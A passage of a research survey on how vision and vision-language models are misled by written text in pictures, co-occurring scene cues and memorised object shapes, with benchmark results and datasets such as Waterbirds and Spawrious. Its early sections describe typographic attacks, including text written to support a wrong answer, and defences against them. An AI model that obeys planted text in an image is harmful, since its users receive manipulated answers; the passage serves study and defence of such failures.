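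Attention shows where a head looks but not what it passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, combined the two. They drew many random directions in the space of a head's output. For each direction, the head sends the summary token an amount *F*:

*F* = Σⱼ *A*ⱼ *V*ⱼ

*A*ⱼ is the share of attention that patch *j* receives, and *V*ⱼ is how strongly the patch's content points in that direction. The influence of a patch is the rate at which *F* changes as the head attends to it more:

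influence of patch *j* = *A*ⱼ × (*V*ⱼ − *F*)

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text, where *V* = 2, and a patch without, where *V* = 0. Then *F* = 1, the text patch has an influence of +0.5, and the other has −0.5. The score keeps only positive influence and compares the average per patch inside and outside the text:

score = text average ÷ (text average + average elsewhere)

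The head in the example scores 1 for this direction. The method averages each head's score over the random directions and selects heads that stand out within their layer. In those heads, it makes the summary token attend only to itself, so the token takes nothing from the patches. The search covers the last fifth of the layers, needs 1,280 pictures without class labels, and took less than a minute for each model.

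The table shows results on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with handwritten labels. Hufe and colleagues reported the Dyslexify figures, and their starting accuracies were within 0.3 points of the ones shown.

| CLIP model | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, Dyslexify | Accuracy, Liu and colleagues | Word named, no change | Word named, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 30.8% | 12.6% |
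| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 71.0% | 68.9% | 39.0% | 21.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 68.3% | 76.2% | 42.0% | 14.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% | 62.0% | 68.8% | 45.8% | 23.4% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

With a stricter threshold, the method selected only four heads in the ViT-H/14, and changing them raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%. This supports the claim that a few heads transmit much of the information about the written word. Errors remain, so either other heads also transmit it or some of these photographs are hard to classify for other reasons.

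Liu and colleagues report an average lead of 6.1 points over Dyslexify across four test sets, but they reran Dyslexify with the same small sample of pictures their own method used. Dyslexify chooses heads by measuring accuracy, so a small sample probably hurts its results more. Compared with the figures Hufe and colleagues published for Dyslexify, the lead was 2.5 to 8.0 points on the three sets both groups tested.

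#### Why this helps answering models less

Dyslexify and the method of Liu and colleagues protect the summary token. LLaVA and similar models also pass the vectors of individual patches to the language model, as Hufe and colleagues point out, and those vectors still contain the word. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the selected heads for every patch in seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the models on questions that can be answered correctly only by ignoring text in the picture. The average gain ranged from 0.01 to 1.7 percentage points, much smaller than for CLIP. Gemma 3 4B, for example, rose from 44.4% to 46.1%.

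### Replacing text that could affect the answer

Another approach edits the picture rather than the model, so it also works for models available only through a paid service. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, first tested which kinds of edit help. They gave two open models 600 questions about pictures with misleading text. Accuracy averaged 57.1% on these pictures and 88.9% on the originals. Changing the look of the text, for example by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object" or with random letters, raised it to 86.6%.

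They then replaced the misleading text with words that varied in their relevance to the question and the picture. Text relevant to the question influenced the answer most. When the text was irrelevant to the question, its relevance to the picture made little difference.

QuISE uses this result in four steps. The answering model lists the text it can read, and a text-detection program locates it. The model then picks out the text that could affect its answer. Editing software makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different words that are irrelevant to both the question and the scene. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer; otherwise it keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

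The agreement rule protects answers to questions that require reading. If someone asks what a shop sign says, the answers should differ because the two copies carry different words, so the original answer stands. The table gives accuracy on 8,558 pictures with misleading text, including results for a simpler defence that prompts the model to look for suspicious text before it answers.

| Model | No defence | Model asked to look for suspicious text | QuISE |
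|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the text caused and turned at most 1.1% of correct answers into wrong ones. The overall figures depend heavily on one kind of attack, misleading text written by a vision-language model, which appears in more than half the pictures. Without a defence, the four models scored between 4.5% and 54.8% on these pictures and between 78.7% and 99.1% on SCAM's handwritten notes. A model that resists a single stray word may therefore still fail when the text is written to support a wrong answer.

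Editing did not lower accuracy on 9,006 ordinary recognition questions that needed no reading, but it did on questions about signs and other text. On those, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual score, compared with only 40% when a single edited copy decided the answer. The agreement rule therefore prevents much of the damage, but not all of it. Deleting the selected text was 0.9 to 2.5 points more effective against attacks, but it lowered the three open models' scores on reading questions by 37 to 42 points more than QuISE did.

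### Two layers of legible text

QuISE can edit only the text that the answering model reports, and models may miss text that people can read. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 pictures that each contain two phrases in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase, mainly in high spatial frequencies, and soft shading spells the other, mainly in low ones. In one picture, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

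Ten people and six recent models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families wrote down what they could read at two image sizes. The table gives the share of phrases they transcribed exactly. The models' ranges include results from both a plain request and a detailed prompt explaining that the picture contained two phrases and how to separate them.

| Image size | Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
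| 512 × 512 pixels | Outline | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shading | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outline | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shading | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

With the detailed prompt, some models gave a second phrase for the large pictures, but it was usually unrelated to the shaded one. Shrinking the picture removed the outlines, and the models then read the shading about as well as people did. They can therefore recognise the shaded letters, and the sharp outlines may have prevented them from doing so in the large pictures. The researchers did not show either phrase alone at full size, so the models may also have trouble with large, blurred letters.

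This transcription test shows that the text a model reads can depend on the size of the picture it receives, so a check for misleading text at one size could miss a phrase that the model reads at another. The test used a single style of lettering, and it does not show whether a hidden phrase would change a model's description of an object.

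## Objects that vision-language models report because the scene suggests them

A vision-language model that answers in words can miss an object because the things that usually appear with it are absent, or report an object that isn't there because those things are present. In *SpurLens*, for example, Llama 3.2, an open model, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but only 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

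The ImageNet classifiers that labelled empty bird feeders as hummingbirds also reported an object that was absent, but they had to pick a label from their list, whereas a model that answers questions can answer no when asked whether an object is present.

### POPE: asking about objects that are not there

Researchers usually call these false reports object hallucination. They once measured it by checking captions for objects absent from the image, but the results depended heavily on how the request was worded. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of LLaVA for captions using four different wordings, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. They therefore introduced POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

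POPE uses 500 photographs from COCO. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects it contains and three about objects it does not. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, by how common they are in the whole collection, or by how often they appear with the objects in the picture. For a photograph of a laptop and a mouse, the last version might include a question about a keyboard.

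The table shows how often three models wrongly reported the absent objects. These rates follow from the published accuracies.

| Model | Present objects recognised | Random absent objects reported | Common absent objects reported | Absent companions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 93% to 94% | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 82% to 83% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA | almost 100% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

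LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, so its results show little about whether a model reports objects because they usually appear with the ones in the picture. InstructBLIP falsely reported objects more often when they were common, and more often still when they usually appear with the ones in the picture.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct reports of objects that COCO's annotators did not label, because POPE treats every unlabeled object as absent. *SpurLens* had to exclude keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from its own count of false reports because they often appear in COCO without a label. Missing labels probably distort the companion questions most, since an unlabeled keyboard is most likely to be next to a laptop. *RePOPE* (2025) examines how annotation errors affect POPE results.

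All three models date from 2023, so the table is a poor guide to current models, but researchers still use POPE. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports that rearranging the image patches a model receives raised its F1 score on the companion questions by 3.1 to 5.0 points. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects the model finds. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and a similar test built from Pascal VOC photographs.

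### SpurLens: searching for the most misleading cue

POPE chooses companion objects by how often they appear in an image collection, while SpurLens tests many possible cues for each object and keeps the one that most affects a given model.

GPT-4 proposes 32 cues for each target. Its answers to further questions are used to remove cues that are part of the target, almost always appear with it or look too much like it. For example, a screen is not a valid cue for a laptop. OWLv2, which detects objects from text descriptions, then looks for the remaining cues in a large set of pictures. A picture's score for a cue is OWLv2's highest confidence in any box with that label, or zero if it finds none.

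For each cue, the researchers took the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest. They asked the model whether each picture contained the target, using three wordings. The gap is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two groups, much like the gap that Wang, Moayeri and colleagues measured with their ranked ImageNet pictures. When every picture contains the target, the gap measures how much recognition depends on the cue, and when none does, it measures how much the cue increases false reports. The table gives averages over the classes in COCO and in a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using the strongest cue for each class.

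| Model | COCO, recognised with cue | COCO, recognised without cue | COCO, false reports with cue | COCO, false reports without cue | ImageNet, false reports with cue | ImageNet, false reports without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
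| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The researchers summarise the effect by saying that false reports rose more than tenfold. On ImageNet, the rise was 18-fold to 26-fold for four models and about tenfold for Qwen3.5, which came out in 2026. On COCO, it was fivefold to eightfold for four models and 23-fold for Qwen3.5. These ratios are unstable because the rates without the cue are close to zero.

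To see how much chance inflates the gap for the strongest cue, the researchers sorted the pictures at random 16 times and kept the largest recognition gap. On COCO, this gap was 8 to 11 points for four of the models, compared with 15 to 20 points with SpurLens, so chance alone could produce about half the reported gap.

A second experiment avoided this selection by using web photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues had collected, which show a spurious cue without its object. Four models falsely reported the object in 3.2% to 12.5% of these photographs, compared with 0.3% to 2.2% of random pictures, a fivefold to elevenfold increase. On COCO, false reports were three to five times as common in pictures from the target's broad category, such as vehicles, as in pictures from other categories. These estimates are safer than the table's and still show a large effect.

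The detector seems reliable enough. People agreed with it in about 90% of the pictures they checked for the cue.

### Where the fault arises

The researchers next deleted the target object's patches from each picture before the image encoder processed it. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 50.2% of the pictures with strong cues and 37.2% of those with weak ones. LLaVA did so in 45.7% and 34.6%, and Llama in 31.5% and 20.4%. These rates are far higher than those in the table, perhaps because such inputs are unfamiliar to the models. The deleted patches may also leave a gap roughly the shape of the object.

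Even when shown a completely black picture, Qwen2-VL reported the object 6.6% of the time and Llama 4.9% of the time, though LLaVA never did. A black picture suggests no particular object, so these errors cannot come from a visual cue.

To test the image encoder separately, the researchers averaged the encoder's output across all the patches in a picture and trained a simple classifier on the averages. For Qwen2-VL's encoder, accuracy was 8.2 points higher with strong cues than with weak ones, compared with about 6 points for the whole model. The researchers conclude that the encoder is partly responsible. The evidence is limited because the classifiers were trained on Hard ImageNet pictures, in which the cues accompany the labels, and could have learned the link from those pictures. The gaps for individual classes also correlated only weakly with the whole model's (0.25).

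#### What prompting changed

The researchers also tried changing the question in five ways. Each cell in the table gives the figures for Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA 1.6, in that order.

| Prompt | False reports with the cue | Recognition without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% / 11.0% / 12.5% | 91.9% / 84.7% / 85.2% |
| Majority vote over three wordings | 8.6% / 7.5% / 11.0% | 92.4% / 87.0% / 86.4% |
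| Describe the picture, then answer | 4.0% / 7.6% / 5.6% | 82.3% / 84.4% / 72.0% |
| Look for key details, beware of the background | 16.4% / 15.1% / 24.6% | 89.3% / 87.0% / 91.2% |
| Warning that lists the possible cues | 5.5% / 4.8% / 11.1% | 85.9% / 63.2% / 81.2% |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 4.8% / 10.3% / 9.5% | 88.9% / 85.6% / 82.7% |

Describing the picture first more than halved the false reports of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, but both models then missed more real objects. The prompt that warned about misleading backgrounds increased false reports in all three models. Only the majority vote improved both measures for every model, and its gains were small. Even naming the strongest cue did not close the gap, although it gives the model information that a user would not normally have.

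### Looking inside CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched the internal components of CLIP, the image encoder in many of these models, for ones that respond to the wrong thing. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's description *x* of a picture as a sum of a few components:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ *v*ⱼ

Each *v*ⱼ is a fixed direction, *a*ⱼ is how strongly the picture activates it, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder had 30,000 components but used at most 64 for any picture. The researchers then estimated how much each component contributes to *y*, the similarity between the picture and a caption:

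relevance of component *j* = *a*ⱼ × ∂*y*/∂*a*ⱼ

The second factor is how fast the similarity changes with the activation, so the product approximates how much CLIP's similarity would fall if the component were switched off.

For each ImageNet class, researchers measured the mean and standard deviation of every component's relevance on pictures of that class. They then took pictures of other things that CLIP matched closely to the class name and flagged any component whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above its mean. They inspected the flagged components and found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds.

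| Kind of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "Crane" matches both the bird and the machine |
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Text in the picture | 21 | A written word matches the class name |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | An object or setting that often accompanies the class |

Most of these failures come from the caption rather than the scene. Longer class descriptions helped CLIP separate correct pictures from misleading ones, raising the AUC by 0.135 for ambiguous words and 0.060 for compound nouns. They did not change the AUC for spurious visual cues, so better wording does not fix the errors that come from the scene.

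Dreyer and colleagues also compared CLIP's caption matching with simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. Caption matching was less affected by spurious cues than the classifiers, but more easily misled by ambiguous names and written text. This result depends partly on the test cases. They include 50 spurious cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet, the dataset used to train the classifiers, which favours caption matching. The ambiguous names were taken from CLIP's own errors, which favours the classifiers.

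A classifier can learn a shortcut from a CLIP model's representations. In one study, researchers used a version of CLIP for skin images to train a classifier to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. One of its most influential components responded to a red tint, which the classifier treated as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. After the researchers retrained the classifier while randomly shifting the representations along the "red" direction, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points.

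### When memory of the object overrides the picture

A familiar object can also lead a model to report details that the picture contradicts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add one leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked "How many legs does this animal have?" Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered correctly 2.12% of the time on average, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

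The full test also covers altered logos, flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The five models averaged 17.05% accuracy across the seven tasks, although they scored 100% on unaltered versions of the familiar subjects. The average falls to about 11% without the yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing gives 50%.

Removing or changing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, so the background contributes to the errors. As the models reasoned for longer, their accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4.

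The image encoders do not seem to be the main obstacle, because a simple classifier trained on their representations of the animals judged the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy. The information about the extra leg was available, but the models failed to use it.

#### Results for newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of generated pictures. The two pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Each question offered four answers.

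| | Usual number of parts | Altered number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | not stated separately | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | not stated separately | 62.1% |

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%. If they were simply poor at counting, their errors would be spread more evenly. Their average accuracy is much higher than the 2.12% for animal legs, but the two tests use different pictures and subjects, so the difference does not measure progress. Within CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures ranged from 20% for insects and similar animals to 82% for housing.

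Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. The models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when the picture had fewer parts than normal, and in 22% to 36% when it had more. The errors on missing parts resemble the false reports in SpurLens, since the rest of the object suggests a part that is not there.

Replacing the subject's name in the question, for example "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, so the models seem to recall the usual number after recognising the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised it by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

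Alzahrani and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for their main results, which may therefore understate what the models can do. Switching it on raised accuracy by only 3.8 points in four open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The researchers did not report this comparison for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

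## Datasets built to expose spurious cues, and how realistic they are

Researchers had to find the spurious cues in ImageNet. To compare training methods, they usually choose a cue themselves instead, link it to the label in the training pictures, and weaken or reverse that link in the test pictures. The resulting datasets are easy to score, but they differ from ordinary photographs in ways that can change the result.

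### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species that includes each bird's outline, and pasting them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from the Places dataset. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

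| Group | Training pictures | Share of training set | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |

The test set splits each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds. With the training proportions, it would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group well. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. A network could therefore misclassify every waterbird on land and still average 98.8%.

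#### What raising the worst group costs

Standard training scored 97.0% on average and 63.7% in the worst group, after a search for the best settings. The researchers compared it with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss = max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

The method keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the picture's group. It scored 93.5% on average and 91.4% in the worst group. Showing the network all four groups equally often gave 95.1% on average and 88.0% in the worst group.

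The example below breaks down the 3.5-point drop in average accuracy by group. The averages in the second-to-last row and the figures for waterbirds on land match the published results. The other group accuracies are invented to fit them.

| Group | Weight in the average | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 99.4% | 94.0% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
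| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Average with training proportions | | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Average over the actual test pictures | | 86.9% | 92.7% |

Group DRO loses about five points on the largest group, where the background is a helpful cue, and gains much more on the two groups where the background is misleading. The average falls by 3.5 points when the groups are weighted by their share of the training set, but rises by almost six points on the test set, where the mix of groups is different.

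Group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from fitting its training pictures perfectly. Without it, worst-group accuracy was only 76.9%, because the network soon classified every training picture correctly and no group had a high loss left to reduce. A strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Adding *C* ÷ √*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* a constant, raised it to 90.5%. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training focuses more on the group the network is most likely to memorise.

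The same settings had the opposite effect on standard training, whose worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data. A reported gain over standard training on Waterbirds therefore means little without the baseline's settings.

#### CLIP on Waterbirds

A CLIP model can classify the Waterbirds pictures by comparing them with captions, without any training on the dataset. Any reliance on the background then comes from its web training data, not from the 95% link that the designers built in. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) used the test pictures this way in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*.

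"Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models" argues that CLIP easily confuses background with object because it has little information about where things are. In its test, models name the class at each position in Pascal VOC photographs and are scored on overlap with human annotations. A CLIP model trained for the paper on 12 million captioned pictures scored 17.5 out of 100, while CLIPpy, a modified version trained on the same pictures, scored 50.8. CLIPpy's image encoder starts from a network trained without labels, and its text encoder also starts from a pretrained model. To describe a picture, CLIPpy takes the highest value of each feature across all patches, whereas CLIP uses a summary token.

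Ranasinghe and colleagues report that CLIPpy resists changes of background at least as well as the best supervised methods designed for the purpose. Its ImageNet accuracy was 45.3%, only slightly below the 46.0% of their CLIP copy. But both are weak classifiers by CLIP's standards, and CLIPpy differs from the copy in several ways at once.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that CLIP models fine-tuned on Waterbirds often learn to rely on the background, the shortcut built into the dataset.

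### CelebA hair colour and Colored MNIST

Sagawa and colleagues built a second test from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. A network decides whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious cue. Of the 162,770 training pictures, 71,629 show non-blond women, 66,874 show non-blond men, 22,880 show blond women and 1,387 show blond men.

About 98% of the men are not blond, so "man" is strong evidence for "not blond". Only 24% of the women are blond, so the cue is much less useful for them. Standard training reached 94.9% average accuracy and 47.8% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO reached 92.9% and 88.9%. The test set has only 180 blond men, so the 47.8% has a standard error of 3.7 points.

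Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA contains unedited photographs, and the link between hair and gender was already in the collection. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) nevertheless argues that researchers should stop using it for benchmarking. CelebA's annotators assigned each person one of two genders by appearance, which the paper says could reinforce harmful views about non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

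Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with their work on invariance, is the most artificial of the common datasets. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on the digit's shape can be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, with the colour matching the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures.

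Colour is therefore the better predictor during training, like grass in the hypothetical example of cows and camels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 12.9% for standard training, far below chance. Most methods designed for such cues average 73% to 76%, about the maximum that the flipped labels allow.

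### Natural contexts and new hospitals

Other datasets use real photographs sorted by setting. In the version of MetaShift that researchers usually test, a network tells cats from dogs, and the spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. NICO++ covers many objects, plants and animals in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water.

Camelyon17, part of the WILDS collection of datasets, is used to test whether a network can detect tumour tissue in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. It consists of small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Staining and scanning differ between hospitals, as X-ray processing does.

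Datasets of natural photographs avoid the marks of editing, but give their designers less control over the cue. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, object that WILDS, NICO and MetaShift lack an explicit, built-in link between setting and label that reverses in the test set. A network may fail on such a dataset because the setting is unfamiliar, even if it never used the setting to predict the label.

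### Spawrious: generated dogs in generated places

Lynch and colleagues set out six requirements for a better benchmark. The pictures should look like photographs, because drawings and damaged images cause errors of their own. There should be more than two classes, so that lucky guesses matter less. The classes should resemble each other, and images within each class should vary, which rules out trivial solutions. Backgrounds should be as detailed as real ones. The training data should come from several environments, so that a method can detect which correlations change between them. The benchmark should also have several levels of difficulty.

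Their dataset has 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six places (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that also varied the dog's fur and pose and the time of day. A second model then captioned every picture, and they discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

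#### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

In a one-to-one correlation, each class has its own background. The table shows the hardest version. The remaining training pictures (3% in one environment and 13% in the other) show the dog on a beach, the only background all breeds share.

| Breed | Training background (97% and 87%) | Test background |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
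| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

Every test background is the training background of another breed, so a network that goes by the background alone gets every test picture wrong.

In a many-to-many correlation, a group of classes shares a group of backgrounds. In the hardest version, all bulldogs and dachshunds in the training set are on a beach or in snow, and all labradors and corgis are on a mountain or in a desert. The test set swaps the two groups of backgrounds. Because the background narrows the choice to two breeds, a network can learn to tell bulldogs from dachshunds and labradors from corgis without learning to tell a bulldog from a labrador. Such a network would label a bulldog on a mountain as a labrador or a corgi.

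All the methods tested scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. The next table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the swapped backgrounds. CORAL and CausIRL train a network to represent pictures from different environments in similar ways.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
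|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.5% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO | 80.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |

The many-to-many sets are harder at the upper two levels, but the level names are only a rough guide to difficulty. Lynch and colleagues chose the levels by how badly standard training did on trial combinations, and offer no theory of what makes one combination harder than another. With a ResNet-50, standard training failed more often on the "medium" many-to-many set than on the "hard" one. The ranking of methods also changed with the network. MMD-AAE had the highest average with a ResNet-18, but with a ResNet-50 it was near the bottom, almost level with standard training.

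### How far the sets resemble real problems

#### Pasting and wrong labels

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found that some of the scenes in Waterbirds already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Some landbird species were also labelled as waterbirds because their names are similar, possibly through a search for "tern" that also matched "Eastern" and "Western". After removing the pictures whose scenes already contained birds and correcting the wrong labels, they measured 80.8% worst-group accuracy for standard training, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had originally reported. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the corrected set.

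Wrong test labels cannot account for the whole difference. Jo and colleagues report that three species were mislabelled. CUB has about 29 test pictures per species, so these make up roughly 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. The rest of the difference may come from cleaner training data, the removed pictures or different training settings, since the 60% figure is not from a rerun by the same team. Group DRO's lead over standard training nevertheless shrinks from about 28 points in the original comparison to less than nine. A fault in the dataset may explain a good part of the well-known failure on Waterbirds.

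*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. These errors matter less here, since mistaking one gull species for another still gives the correct label "waterbird".

Pasting itself probably does less harm in Waterbirds than in ImageNet-9, because Waterbirds uses pasted pictures for both training and testing, so the network has already seen cut edges by the time it is tested.

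#### One known cue and two labels

Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST each have two labels and one cue with two values, so a misleading cue always suggests the one wrong label. With 1,000 classes, an unusual background may not suggest any particular wrong label. Tests with ImageNet-OOC1k found that accuracy depends on how unrelated the scene is to the object.

The designers also know the cue in advance, which developers usually do not. The fine-tuning paper, for instance, had to inspect a CLIP model to discover that it associated pacifiers with babies' faces. Sagawa and colleagues tested how precisely the cue must be known. On CelebA, they replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as "smiling", which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct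 cue and 37.8% for standard training. A close guess at the cue can therefore be enough.

#### The strength of the link

In Waterbirds, the cue matches the label in 95% of training pictures, and in the many-to-many sets of Spawrious the link between the two groups is perfect. The cues that researchers found in existing collections were often rarer. Most of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures show no feeder, for example, and most of Pascal VOC's horse pictures have no copyright tag. Medical data can come closer to the designed sets, as the chest drains did. A strong link leaves few exceptions to learn from, so a method that works in that setting may help less where exceptions are common.

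#### Tuning on group labels

Some methods are meant to train without group labels. One of them, JTT, trains a network twice, and the second time gives more weight to the pictures the first network got wrong. But researchers usually choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which must then have group labels. In the comparison by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% with this tuning and 40.6% without it, below the 47.2% of standard training. LfF, which also looks for pictures that contradict the shortcut, fell from 77.2% to 24.4%.

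MaskTune reached 78.0% without group labels. It hides the image regions that a trained network relied on most, then trains the network for one more pass, which forces it to use other evidence.

Waterbirds also makes tuning easier because its validation set is balanced. Sagawa and colleagues say that an ordinary validation set would be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

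#### A different rare group at test time

In benchmarks, the rare group also usually looks the same in training and testing. Jo and colleagues changed this in new versions of the standard sets. In their CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in the training pictures and wear glasses in the test pictures. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group DRO, from 91.0% to 56.3% for another method, PDE, and from 90.4% to 72.1% for their own method. Their method trains the network to tolerate small shifts in its internal representation of each picture, with larger shifts for smaller groups.

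One Waterbirds experiment trained models with only waterfowl in the rare group and tested them on seabirds. Group DRO scored 91.7% on this test, 2.4 points below its 94.1% on the standard test with corrected labels. A high worst-group score may therefore depend on which few pictures represent the rare group.

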